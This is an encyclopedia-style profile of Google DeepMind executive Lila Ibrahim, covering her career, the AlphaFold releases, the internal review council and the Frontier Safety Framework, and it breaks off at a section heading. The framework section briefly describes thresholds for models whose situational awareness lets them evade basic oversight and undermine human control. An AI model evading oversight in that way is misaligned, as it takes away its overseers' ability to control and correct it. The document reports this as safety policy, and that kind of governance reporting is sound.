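# Lila Ibrahim on responsible development and governance at Google DeepMind

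## Lila Ibrahim's career and her posts at Google DeepMind

Lila Ibrahim is an American engineer and technology executive. In April 2018 she became the first chief operating officer of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence laboratory that Google owns. For nearly eight years she ran the operations that supported its research. Her teams came to include those that deal with ethics, safety and governments, and she co-chaired the internal council that reviews the laboratory's projects. In January 2026 she moved to the post of chief AI readiness officer, where she works to prepare institutions and the public for more capable AI.

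Ibrahim did not come from AI research, which affects how far readers can rely on her statements. She knows firsthand which teams exist, whom they consult and how a worrying project reaches senior management, but when she talks about what a model can do, or how likely people are to lose control of one, she is mostly passing on colleagues' views. She also speaks as a company officer, and much of the public record on her consists of interviews and of short biographies on conference and institute websites. Even TIME's profile *Lila Ibrahim* (2026), which marked her second appearance on the magazine's list of influential people in AI, ends with a disclosure that TIME has a technology partnership with Google.

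Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that Google had formed it by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other large AI group, which had been part of Google Research. Google said it merged them because a single unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" and speed up progress. Ibrahim kept her title through the merger.

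The laboratory's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Its work falls under Google's AI Principles, the published rules for what the company will and will not do with AI. Google issued them in 2018, the year Ibrahim joined the laboratory, and revised them in February 2025.

### Intel, Kleiner Perkins and Coursera

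Ibrahim studied electrical engineering at Purdue University in Indiana and then spent 18 years at the chipmaker Intel. She describes that time in Masters of Scale's *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*, a 2025 podcast interview. She helped design the Pentium microprocessor, and in the 1990s she moved to Japan to work on DVD and USB before either was widely known. Later she was chief of staff to Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, and ran a group that made products for emerging markets.

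Accounts differ on which of those two jobs came last. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, a profile for Fortune, writes that Ibrahim was the chief of staff "in charge of 85,000 people" when she left Intel in 2010. Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, a recruitment-site page that looks like a copy of her LinkedIn profile, lists her as chief of staff from 2004 to 2007 and then as general manager of the emerging markets group until 2010. The second version is more likely, because Intel employed roughly 85,000 people in total and a chief of staff assists the person in charge of them.

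She went from Intel to Kleiner Perkins, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, where she worked with the investor John Doerr. She told Masters of Scale that she learned what questions investors ask young companies while she was there, and that she missed building things. So she joined Coursera, an online education company the firm had invested in, when it had about 40 employees. She became its chief operating officer and president.

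Ibrahim draws one reassuring lesson about AI from these years. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, she recalls, people asked whether computers would displace farmers and teachers. Instead, computers changed how they worked and opened possibilities they had not imagined. She expects entrepreneurs to find uses for AI that are just as hard to foresee. But this is a single precedent, and it concerns work. It provides very little evidence about whether people can keep control of highly capable AI systems, and Ibrahim lists losing control among the long-term risks in the same interview.

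Her other lesson, she says, came from three decades in technology, including the build-out of the internet, which taught her to think about responsibility from the very beginning of a project. A company that releases an AI model can put it in the hands of millions of people in many countries at once, so there is little time to correct a mistake before it spreads. She concludes that countries need to cooperate. She told TIME more generally that she had seen what happens "when we get technology right, and what happens when we don't". The profile gives no example of technology going wrong. A concrete failure from Intel or Coursera would show what she thinks the warning signs are.

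### Fifty hours of interviews

After Coursera, Ibrahim planned to take a year off to work on her education charity, Team4Tech. She was not looking for a job in AI when Doerr, who sat on the board of Google's parent company Alphabet, asked her to meet an entrepreneur. She agreed to a single meeting as a favour to Doerr.

She spent 50 hours in interviews, which Royle places in 2017. Ibrahim presents them as time she needed to make up her own mind and DeepMind needed to judge her. She gave Masters of Scale two practical reasons for her doubts: she had no background in machine learning or AI, and she lived in Silicon Valley while the job was in London. CNN's short film about the interviews, *Why the COO of one of the world's foremost AI companies spent...*, adds another consideration. CNN introduces it as her account of weighing the risks and benefits of working on AI at all.

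Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that she took the job because it felt like "a moral calling", though she allowed that the phrase might sound cheesy. She said that people who build technology owe it to society to build with the communities that will live with the result. She was speaking more than seven years after the decision, and said she had had no idea how far the industry would shift in that time. The remark is good evidence of how she understood her work in 2025, but weaker evidence of what she foresaw in 2017, when few people outside the field were talking about AI in those terms.

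### What she ran as chief operating officer

DeepMind had existed for eight years without a chief operating officer when it hired Ibrahim for the role. It described the job as working alongside its chief executive to "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". In the announcement, DeepMind praised her advocacy for social impact but did not put her in charge of ethics, safety or policy.

Her remit then widened, and the surviving descriptions of it can be put in rough order. Constellation Research's *Lila Ibrahim* is probably the earliest. It is undated, but it calls the company DeepMind, which suggests that it predates the 2023 merger. In it, Ibrahim writes in the first person that she guides teams in engineering, programme management and operations, as well as the virtual environments DeepMind used. She also mentions building a culture and processes for "responsible science and innovation".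 Responsibility was part of how she managed the company at this stage, and there is no sign yet that she oversaw a department for it.

By June 2023, Ibrahim was explaining the company's safety policy to the press. *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) is a Next Web interview in which, according to its subtitle, the laboratory's COO "shares her strategy".

Two biographies written after the merger show the range of functions Ibrahim had taken on. World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim* lists operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and people and culture, and describes her as chair of the company's "cross-functional responsibility and AI for Good initiatives". Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*, written after TIME first named her among the most influential people in AI in 2023, lists partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal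 affairs, communications and government relations. Neither still lists engineering. The World Economic Forum biography also omits legal affairs, and the Milken one omits operations, but these are speaker biographies and may simply have been shortened.

Ibrahim described her role most clearly in the Masters of Scale interview, near the end of her time in the job. She said it had "evolved quite a lot" and divided it into three parts. She oversaw the central operations through which the company delivers research and products to the market. She also oversaw all of its work on responsibility and on frontier safety, which concerns severe risks from the most capable models. The third part, which she "now" oversaw as well, was external engagement, from talks with policymakers about the direction of AI to projects for social good.

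Ibrahim was responsible both for releasing products and for the teams whose job includes finding reasons to delay or change them, an unusual combination for one executive. A head of responsibility who also controls operations can build checks into the way projects run and cannot easily be left out of meetings. The drawback is that a conflict between a launch date and a safety concern may be settled within one person's remit, where nobody else sees it. Ibrahim treats the two duties as compatible. She told Masters of Scale that the company should manage risk while investing in the opportunity, and that the opportunity is why many of its staff are there.

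### Chief AI readiness officer

In January 2026 Ibrahim moved from chief operating officer to readiness officer. TIME describes her new task as helping to prepare the world for rapidly advancing AI. In practice, this means anticipating what models will be able to do and working with governments and outside experts on the consequences. She believes every AI company will someday have an officer with this title.

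The Stackforce profile, which dates from about four months into the new job, lists four groups under her:

- the Frontier AI Global Affairs team
- the Strategic Initiatives and Public Engagement Lab
- the Impact Accelerator, the name of which echoes the "impact acceleration for social good" she had described as part of her old job
- the Responsibility team

This list keeps the outward-facing and responsibility work from her description of the old post, but omits central operations. The profile does not mention frontier safety by name, so it is unclear whether she kept that work. Royle calls the move a promotion, and it may well have raised her standing, but the new remit is narrower and took her away from the daily running of the laboratory. Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced a new chief operating officer, and it is not publicly known who took over her former duties.

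### The change of leadership in August 2026

Seven months later, the leadership above her changed too. On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis explained the new arrangement to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since its founding, gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) described the move as formally completing a shift Hassabis had already begun, away from management and towards AGI strategy and science.

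Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the unit as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. His brief, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some employees took the difference in title as a further loss of influence for a unit that was once independent. Kavukcuoglu works in Google's headquarters area in Mountain View, California, some 6,000 miles from Hassabis in London (Fortune, 2026).

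Axios reported that when the change came, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, several leading researchers had left for competitors, and employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement letting the Pentagon use Google's technology. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day as Hassabis's move, though a Google spokesperson said the two were unconnected. Google did not attribute the new leadership to the delays. Ibrahim stayed, and a week later Royle counted her among the most senior executives "left standing".

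It is harder to judge how the change affects her authority. She joined DeepMind as Hassabis's partner in running it, and he no longer runs it. But her current subject is close to his. Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI, and Hassabis will continue to advise Kavukcuoglu. The memo passages quoted by 9to5Google do not mention Ibrahim or who she reports to.

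Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. This appears to be the Responsibility team on Ibrahim's list. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a campaign group's account of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the team's work as testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect their users.

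Some members of the team feared that they would lose access to Gemini's developers and would then not know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them inform the safety of its models. Both claims could be true, since a team can gain influence over company policy while losing daily contact with engineers. For tests of dangerous capabilities, that contact probably matters more than influence over policy.

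Google does not appear to have said whether Ibrahim still leads the Responsibility team. The most recent description of her post is probably *Lila Ibrahim*, a biography on the site of Team4Tech, the charity she co-founded. It must date from after TIME's list of 27 August because it counts both of her appearances there. It still gives her title as chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind and says she leads teams that work across industry, education, government and civil society, but it does not name the Responsibility team.

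## What Ibrahim means by responsible development

Ibrahim has argued in both of her posts that a company has to deal from the start of a project with the harm its AI might do, because by the end it is too late to do it well. In 2025 she told Masters of Scale that responsibility "should never be a bolt-on". A year later she told TIME that responsibility and safety "can't be an afterthought". Ibrahim (2022) called this approach a moral imperative in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, an essay for DeepMind's website whose title uses the company's phrase for it.

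### The argument against a "bolt-on"

She makes the argument in pieces, across several interviews. In order, the pieces are:

1. A released AI model reaches millions of people in many countries at once.
2. The people who funded the internet and social media did not discuss the risks as they should have.
3. So a company must think about harm from the moment it chooses what to research, and not only in the final tests before release.

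The point about reach holds for a product like Gemini, which Google can release to an enormous audience overnight. But the same central control lets Google change or withdraw the model for everyone, which Intel could never do with chips it had already sold. A company loses this option when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model. How much a company must get right before release therefore depends on the kind of release, a distinction Ibrahim doesn't make in her remark.

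Ibrahim's evidence about earlier technology is her own recollection. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*, quotes her as saying that those making investment decisions did not "talk about the risks in the way that we should have". To her credit, she says "we", having worked in venture capital herself. But she names no investment and no danger that a discussion would have caught, and investors might have discussed the risks and invested anyway. In the same interview, she said the pandemic was a reminder that catastrophic risks are not always the ones people see coming. That is a sensible warning, but it weakens the case for relying on early discussion, because people can't discuss risks they haven't thought of.

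Even if both premises are true, they show only that a company should look for harm before release. To show that it should start looking when it chooses its research, Ibrahim needs the further premise that some faults become hard to remove once a system exists. She comes close to stating this premise when she talks about LearnLM, Google's AI models for teaching. Asked how the company keeps such models from making things up, she said developers have to be clear about what they are trying to achieve when they train a model. The company consulted teachers and specialists in learning so that they would have a say in how LearnLM developed.

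This argument is persuasive for a system's purpose and training, which are easier to get right at the start than to fix later. It is less persuasive for dangerous abilities. Developers may discover these only by testing the finished model, so they need late testing as well as an early start.

### Kinds of risk and ways of working

Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that the company sees risk as a continuum. It runs from bias and misinformation at the near end, through misuse by people with bad intentions, to long-term questions about who is in control and whose values the technology follows.

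These risks differ more in their remedies than in when they arrive, although the word "continuum" suggests that timing is the main difference. A company can reduce bias by using broader data and listening to more kinds of people. To reduce misuse, it has to limit what a model will do or who can have it. Keeping control of a very capable system is an unsolved research problem, and consulting users will not solve it. A remedy for one risk can also make another worse. If a company gives a model away, outsiders can find its biases, but people who want to do harm can also use it.

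Most of Ibrahim's concrete examples are of near-term risks. In her 2022 essay, she warns about AI that amplifies human prejudice in hiring and policing. She takes long-term risks seriously, including human extinction, but says less about what a project team should do about them.

In June 2023 Ibrahim described four parts of DeepMind's strategy to The Next Web. The laboratory follows the scientific method, which to her means testing hypotheses and submitting results to peer review. It has people from different fields work together, for instance on an internal review committee that includes ethicists, security specialists and machine learning researchers. It works from shared principles. It also consults communities that the technology affects and outside experts on subjects from persuasion to biosecurity. It uses their feedback to retrain its models.

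Peer review, mixed teams and outside advice help the company find problems, but it states what it will refuse to do only in its principles. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) reproduces DeepMind's Operating Principles as they stood at the time. These ruled out weapons and surveillance technology, among other things, and any technology likely to cause "overall harm". The word "overall" leaves the company to weigh harm against benefit for itself, and a reader cannot tell from the strategy how much danger would stop a project.

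### Why she pairs risk with benefit

In 2000 Ibrahim took a sabbatical from Intel and spent two months at the orphanage in Lebanon where her father grew up, installing 20 computers and teaching students and staff to use them. She writes in her essay that the trip made her realise how many of the products she worked on would never reach millions of people, and that this gap was making inequality worse. The experience helps to explain why she treats spreading the benefits of AI as part of responsibility, and why she would see withholding a useful technology as harmful too.

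She told Royle that two questions keep her up at night: whether the company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks, and whether it is doing everything it can to maximise the opportunity. The two "go hand in hand", she said. This could mean only that a company must always ask both questions, which is hard to dispute, or that progress on one goal usually brings progress on the other, which needs evidence.

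Her example in the Masters of Scale interview is Astra, a research prototype of an AI assistant. She says the company first demonstrated Astra when it published a report on the ethics of advanced AI assistants, because it wanted people to discuss the opportunity, the risk and the vocabulary together. This is a good way to start a public debate, and it supports the modest reading of her claim, since the company addressed both questions at once. She does not say that the report changed anything about Astra. The example would be much more informative about how the company develops its products if the report's findings had led the team to drop a feature or delay a launch.

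### The AlphaFold release

AlphaFold is better evidence, because outside advice did change a decision in this case. The system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists need these shapes to understand diseases and design drugs, and finding one by experiment could take years. Ibrahim co-wrote the company's account of the release with four others.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues explain that DeepMind chose protein folding because the problem had clear measures of success and a large potential benefit. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP predict protein structures that other scientists have only just found by experiment. While preparing for the 2020 contest, DeepMind realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem, and began to ask how the system could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it.

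So the inquiry they describe began well before release, but after the research had largely succeeded. Ibrahim's own standard for early responsibility starts with the choice of what to research, so this example falls somewhat short of it.

DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the areas these questions touched, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Their advice affected the release in several ways:

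- On danger, the discussions persuaded DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because so many practical barriers remained. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access.
- On accuracy, DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence. The experts convinced it to keep them and label them clearly.
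- On fairness, they urged it to give practical help to underfunded fields, such as research on neglected tropical diseases.

The reversal on low-confidence predictions is the clearest support for the bolder reading of "hand in hand", because the confidence labels made the tool both safer and more useful. A biologist who can see the confidence score knows when to trust a prediction and when to run an experiment instead, so the predictions didn't have to be left out to keep biologists from relying on bad structures. According to The Next Web, low confidence is also a good sign that a protein is disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape.

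DeepMind's internal review committee endorsed the release plan. In 2021 DeepMind published its methods and code and opened a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. The database first covered the proteins in the human body, and by 2022 it held over 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein. Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that when DeepMind noticed low use in Africa, it worked with researchers there on a programme to train local trainers.

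Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that more than three million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. They also cite an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2, the version released in 2021, submit over 40% more new experimental structures. The benefit is well established, but the consultation is harder to assess because the company does not name the experts or publish what they said. It says that "many" of them favoured free access, but not what the others thought.

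### AlphaFold 3

When the company released the next version three years later, it did not publish the code with the paper. AlphaFold 3, published in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery spin-out from DeepMind that Hassabis also ran. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, the site at first allowed ten requests a day, later 20, and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so users could not test a new drug candidate. Meanwhile, Isomorphic was using the model on its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

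Within days, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature* by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that other scientists could neither check the paper's claims nor build on them. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run, but by the letter's estimate, turning it into working software would take months.

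Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, also objected, telling GEN that outsiders had spent a great deal of time studying where AlphaFold 2 failed after it came out, and that nobody could do the same for AlphaFold 3 without the weights. Ibrahim had put the scrutiny of peer review first among the four parts of her strategy, but a peer reviewer of AlphaFold 3 could not examine the software.

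The company's own assessment gives little support to the idea that it held the code back for biosecurity reasons. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, brought up biosecurity when she told Retraction Watch that the journal considers "the potential implications for biosecurity" in deciding whether authors must share code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein...*, 2024). In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues describe consultations with more than 50 experts and a review by the internal council. They conclude that the model "can be safely released" and adds no material risk compared with other tools already available. They do describe one safety restriction: the website would block a small number of viral protein sequences, as a trial of filters that more powerful models might need.

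The company's stated reason was commercial. *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024) quotes Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, as saying the company had to balance scientific access against "Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Johnson, a doctoral student who signed the open letter, is a partisan in the dispute, but the quotation comes from an interview Kohli gave to *Nature*'s news team.

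After more than 500 people signed the letter, the company promised to release the model to academics within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release of the code and weights to 11 November 2024. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reprints part of *Nature*'s report, according to which anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic scientists could get the weights, on request. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) quotes terms that limit the weights and their output to non-commercial organisations. If biosecurity had been the main worry in May, one would expect the company to explain in November what had made the model safer to share.

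None of these accounts includes Ibrahim's view of the decision. The decision does expose a gap in her two questions, which cover risk and opportunity but not the company's revenue. With the first AlphaFold, none of these three considerations weighed against giving the predictions away. With AlphaFold 3, revenue conflicted with scientific benefit, and the company put revenue first for six months. When Ibrahim told the AlphaFold story to Masters of Scale in 2025, she talked about the free database and fair access to it, but not the later restrictions.

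### When benefit and safety conflict

Neither release shows what Ibrahim's approach requires when a useful model is also dangerous, because DeepMind judged that both versions of AlphaFold added little risk. The experts who advised on the first version all favoured sharing more, so that release did little to test DeepMind's willingness to hold back.

A tool that designs new proteins would be a harder test. Griffin and colleagues report that biosecurity specialists worry that such tools might help an attacker make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. They stress that AlphaFold is not a tool of this kind. Google DeepMind has since built AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to chosen targets.

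In one case, the company gave up some openness for safety. In September 2023 it published AlphaMissense, a model that helps scientists understand rare genetic diseases. Johnson recounts that it released the code but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications", after its responsible AI team and an outside biosafety expert had assessed the question. Other researchers could rebuild the model with a lot of work, but someone who wanted to misuse it could not simply download it. AlphaMissense is a better example for Ibrahim than the more famous AlphaFold, because the company made the model less useful to science in order to reduce a risk.

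### Kaizen and harms that no one can undo

Ibrahim accepts that the company will make mistakes. She told Masters of Scale that AI "isn't perfect technology", and that when problems occur, what matters is how quickly the company can respond and learn. She calls this *kaizen*, Japanese for continuous improvement, a term she picked up while working for Intel in Japan. She says a system improves through many small changes, as long as everyone who works on it keeps looking for weaknesses and is humble enough to admit them.

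Her example is Coursera. When she arrived in 2013, courses ran a few times a year with strict deadlines. The company switched to courses that people could start at any time and take at their own pace. Enrolment rose, but fewer people finished. It then tried sessions that began several times a month, with suggested weekly goals, which worked better. Coursera could recover from both mistakes because it could see the problem in its completion rates and change the format, and students who had dropped out could enrol again.

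AI does not always allow for this. A company can retrain a biased hiring model, but the people it turned down do not get those jobs back. Misuse is harder to correct, because a company cannot recall weights it has published or undo serious harm that someone has already done with a model. If people lost control of a very capable system, they might have no chance to correct anything. Kaizen also fits poorly with Ibrahim's own argument about reach. Quick repair is least dependable when a mistake can spread to millions of people before anyone notices, which is the situation that worries her.

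The order of the AlphaFold 3 release suggests a partial answer. The company first offered the model through a website, which it could have changed or closed at any time. Six months later it handed out the weights, which it could not take back. It seems to have chosen this order for commercial reasons, but a cautious company could deliberately do the same, learning from the website before deciding whether to hand out the weights.

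Kaizen can also help before a dangerous model exists. DeepMind tried out its filter for viral sequences on a model it considered safe, where a mistake would do little harm, and could apply the lessons to a riskier one. Such practice is useful even against harms that no update could reverse. But at some point a new model will be too dangerous to practise on. The company has to recognise this before releasing the model, and kaizen doesn't help it do so.

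## The internal review council and the limits of its authority

To hold back a dangerous model, a company needs people who can recognise the danger and have enough authority to delay the release. At Google DeepMind, much of this work falls to an internal review group that Ibrahim has co-chaired. The company's descriptions of the group since 2022 differ on how much it can decide.

### From the 2022 committee to the present council

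In 2022 DeepMind called the group, which had endorsed the AlphaFold releases, the Institutional Review Committee (IRC). A rotating mix of experts met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the reviewers regularly found ways to spread a technology's benefits, suggested work "to change or slow", and identified projects that needed outside advice. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues do not mention any power to forbid a project.

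DeepMind had its own rules at the time, the Operating Principles. They consisted of six commitments, such as scientific integrity and accountability to people, and four kinds of technology that DeepMind refused to pursue: weapons, surveillance, anything likely to cause overall harm, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

By April 2024 the company was writing about a "longstanding" Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC). That description suggests the RSC is probably the IRC under a new name or its direct successor. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper by the company's researchers, describes the RSC as a panel of senior Google DeepMind experts. Senior people are harder for a project team to ignore than a rotating group of colleagues, but they are more likely to have their own launches to protect.

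According to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*, the RSC evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises the teams doing the highest-impact work. This description does not mention the Operating Principles. Ibrahim co-chairs the council with Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. A second body, the AGI Safety Council, works closely with the RSC and deals with extreme risks from future AGI systems. Shane Legg, a co-founder and now chief AGI scientist, leads it.

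It is not publicly known whether Ibrahim still co-chairs the RSC. The web page lists her as co-chair, but it also lists her as chief operating officer, a title she gave up in January 2026, so at least part of it is out of date. King was still vice president for responsibility in February 2026, when she co-signed the announcement of Google's yearly responsibility report (Richardson and King (2026), in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*).

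### How a new model goes through review

The fullest account of the process is in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the models of that name. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. While the team is still developing the model, the RSC reads early ethics and safety assessments of its new abilities and gives feedback.
2. After training, a group outside the development team runs "assurance evaluations". It holds back its test data, which makes it harder for developers to train the model to pass.
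3. If the model has new abilities or is much better than the last one, outside specialists and a government body test it as well.
4. The company tests for the dangerous abilities listed in its Frontier Safety Framework.
5. The RSC reviews the results of the assurance evaluations and "informs release decisions".

The council can also ask for research. When internal reviewers looked at early models that handled text, images and video, they found that the company lacked good ways to measure discriminatory bias across these formats. Researchers then worked on bias tests for models that describe images and videos in words. After AlphaFold, this is the clearest published example of internal review changing something at the laboratory. The review led to a better test, but the paper does not mention a delay to any model.

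The Frontier Safety Framework, which the company first published in May 2024, covers only severe risks. It is based on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could make severe harm more likely. In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches one of these levels if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Other levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation of people's beliefs, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

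The company tests its models for early signs of these abilities and sets an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model crosses the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the level and draw up a response plan. A model that has reached a critical level needs a safety case before release, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

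The April 2026 version also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has become less specific about who must accept the safety case. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) listed the AGI Safety Council, the RSC and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would review and approve response plans, which might put release, or even further development, on hold. Version 3.0, from September 2025, left the decision on the safety case to "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 keeps that phrase, and its new one-paragraph section on governance names no council.

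*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels and tighter security but criticises this section for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It also notes that the new version says "Google" where earlier versions said "Google DeepMind".

The standard for accepting a risk is flexible too. When reviewers decide whether a model that could help attackers is safe enough to release, they may consider what other companies already offer. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's is just as capable and has weak safeguards. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Companies can then always answer a reviewer's objection by saying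 that the ability is already available elsewhere.

### Advice, approval and veto

A review group can have three kinds of power. It can give advice, which a team may ignore. It can have the power to approve work, so the team has to wait for a yes, though a more senior executive may be able to overrule a no. It can also have a veto, which nobody in the company can overrule.

Public documents show that the RSC gives advice, but they are inconsistent about whether it also has approval power. *Imagen 3* (2024), the report on an image generator, has the strongest wording. It states that the RSC reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". Six months later, version 2.0 of the framework gave the RSC a possible role in approving response plans, alongside two other councils and only for models that had crossed an alert threshold. In the Gemini report of July 2025, the council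 only "informs" the decision.

The most recent account, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, names a different body as the one that "approves model releases": Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Products that use the models go through separate reviews. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members sits above these forums and makes recommendations on long-term questions. The report's summary of them leaves out the RSC.

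This could mean that the council lost power between 2024 and 2026, or it could mean very little, because different people wrote these documents and may not have chosen their verbs carefully. The forum might also include the council's members. Still, the February report is the only one of these documents meant to explain who approves what, so the safest reading is that the RSC now advises and the forum approves.

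None of these documents gives the RSC a veto. If the council objected to a launch and the head of the laboratory wanted to go ahead, no published rule would stop the launch. The council's advice can still carry a lot of weight, depending on who gives it. While Ibrahim was chief operating officer, a team that ignored the council was also ignoring the executive who ran the laboratory's operations. Her new post does not appear to include those operations, so even if she still co-chairs the council, its advice may be easier to set aside.

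No project is publicly known to have ended because the IRC or the RSC objected. DeepMind wrote in 2022 that reviewers regularly suggested slowing or changing work, but gave no example of a project they had slowed. A company has good reasons to keep such cases private, since a cancelled project can reveal its research plans, so the lack of public examples doesn't show that the council approves everything. But it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the council is strict or lenient. DeepMind could help them without revealing secrets by publishing how many projects the council reviews each year and how many it delays or rejects.

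### Military customers and the 2024 letter

The council's limits are clearest in military work, where many of the important decisions are sales that another part of Google makes.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. They also hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used it. The board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles, which apply to the whole company. In 2021 the leaders tried to win more autonomy from Google and failed. DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023.

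Those early plans would have given people outside Google's management some say over how DeepMind's technology was used. The RSC is a much weaker substitute, since its members work for the company and apply rules that the company can rewrite.

On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. The letter avoided taking a side in any particular conflict, but it linked to TIME's reporting on Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its defence ministry. The signatories argued that any involvement with the military or weapons makers went against the AI Principles and damaged the laboratory's standing as a leader in ethical AI. They asked its leaders to:

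- investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud customers
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology
- set up a new governance body to keep military customers from using it in future

Google told TIME that it follows its AI Principles. It said Nimbus was for Israeli government ministries that use its commercial cloud and agree to its terms, and was not meant for classified or very sensitive work, or for military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence. The letter had already called this kind of answer inadequate because it did not deny that the technology enabled violence or unlawful surveillance. Google could still reasonably argue that it had not broken its own rules, since the principles in force in 2024 ruled out building weapons but did not forbid selling AI to a military.

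Executives were asked about the letter at a staff meeting in June, and Ibrahim answered. Her reply is publicly known only from meeting notes that TIME saw. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance. She added that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its cloud customers, and that she had joined the company and stayed because of Google's record on safe and responsible AI.

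Her first assurance concerns what DeepMind itself does. But a model like Gemini leaves the laboratory as a general tool, not a weapons application, and Google Cloud can sell it to a defence ministry whose staff then decide how to use it. DeepMind could keep Ibrahim's promise while a military customer used its model to choose targets. One employee had told TIME that April, about military contracts, "I do think this isn't really our decision any more".

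The second assurance is meant to cover that gap, but it depends on enforcement. Google's policy forbids customers from using its products for violence that can cause death or serious injury. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company can see little of what government customers do on its systems. If they are right, Google may be unable to tell when a customer breaks the rule.

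The RSC has no publicly described authority over Google Cloud's contracts. It reviews the laboratory's own projects and collaborations, so even if it did that well, it could miss the sale that worried the signatories. This helps explain their third demand, for a body that could oversee the technology once it reached customers. Four people told TIME that, three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands.

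### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon agreement

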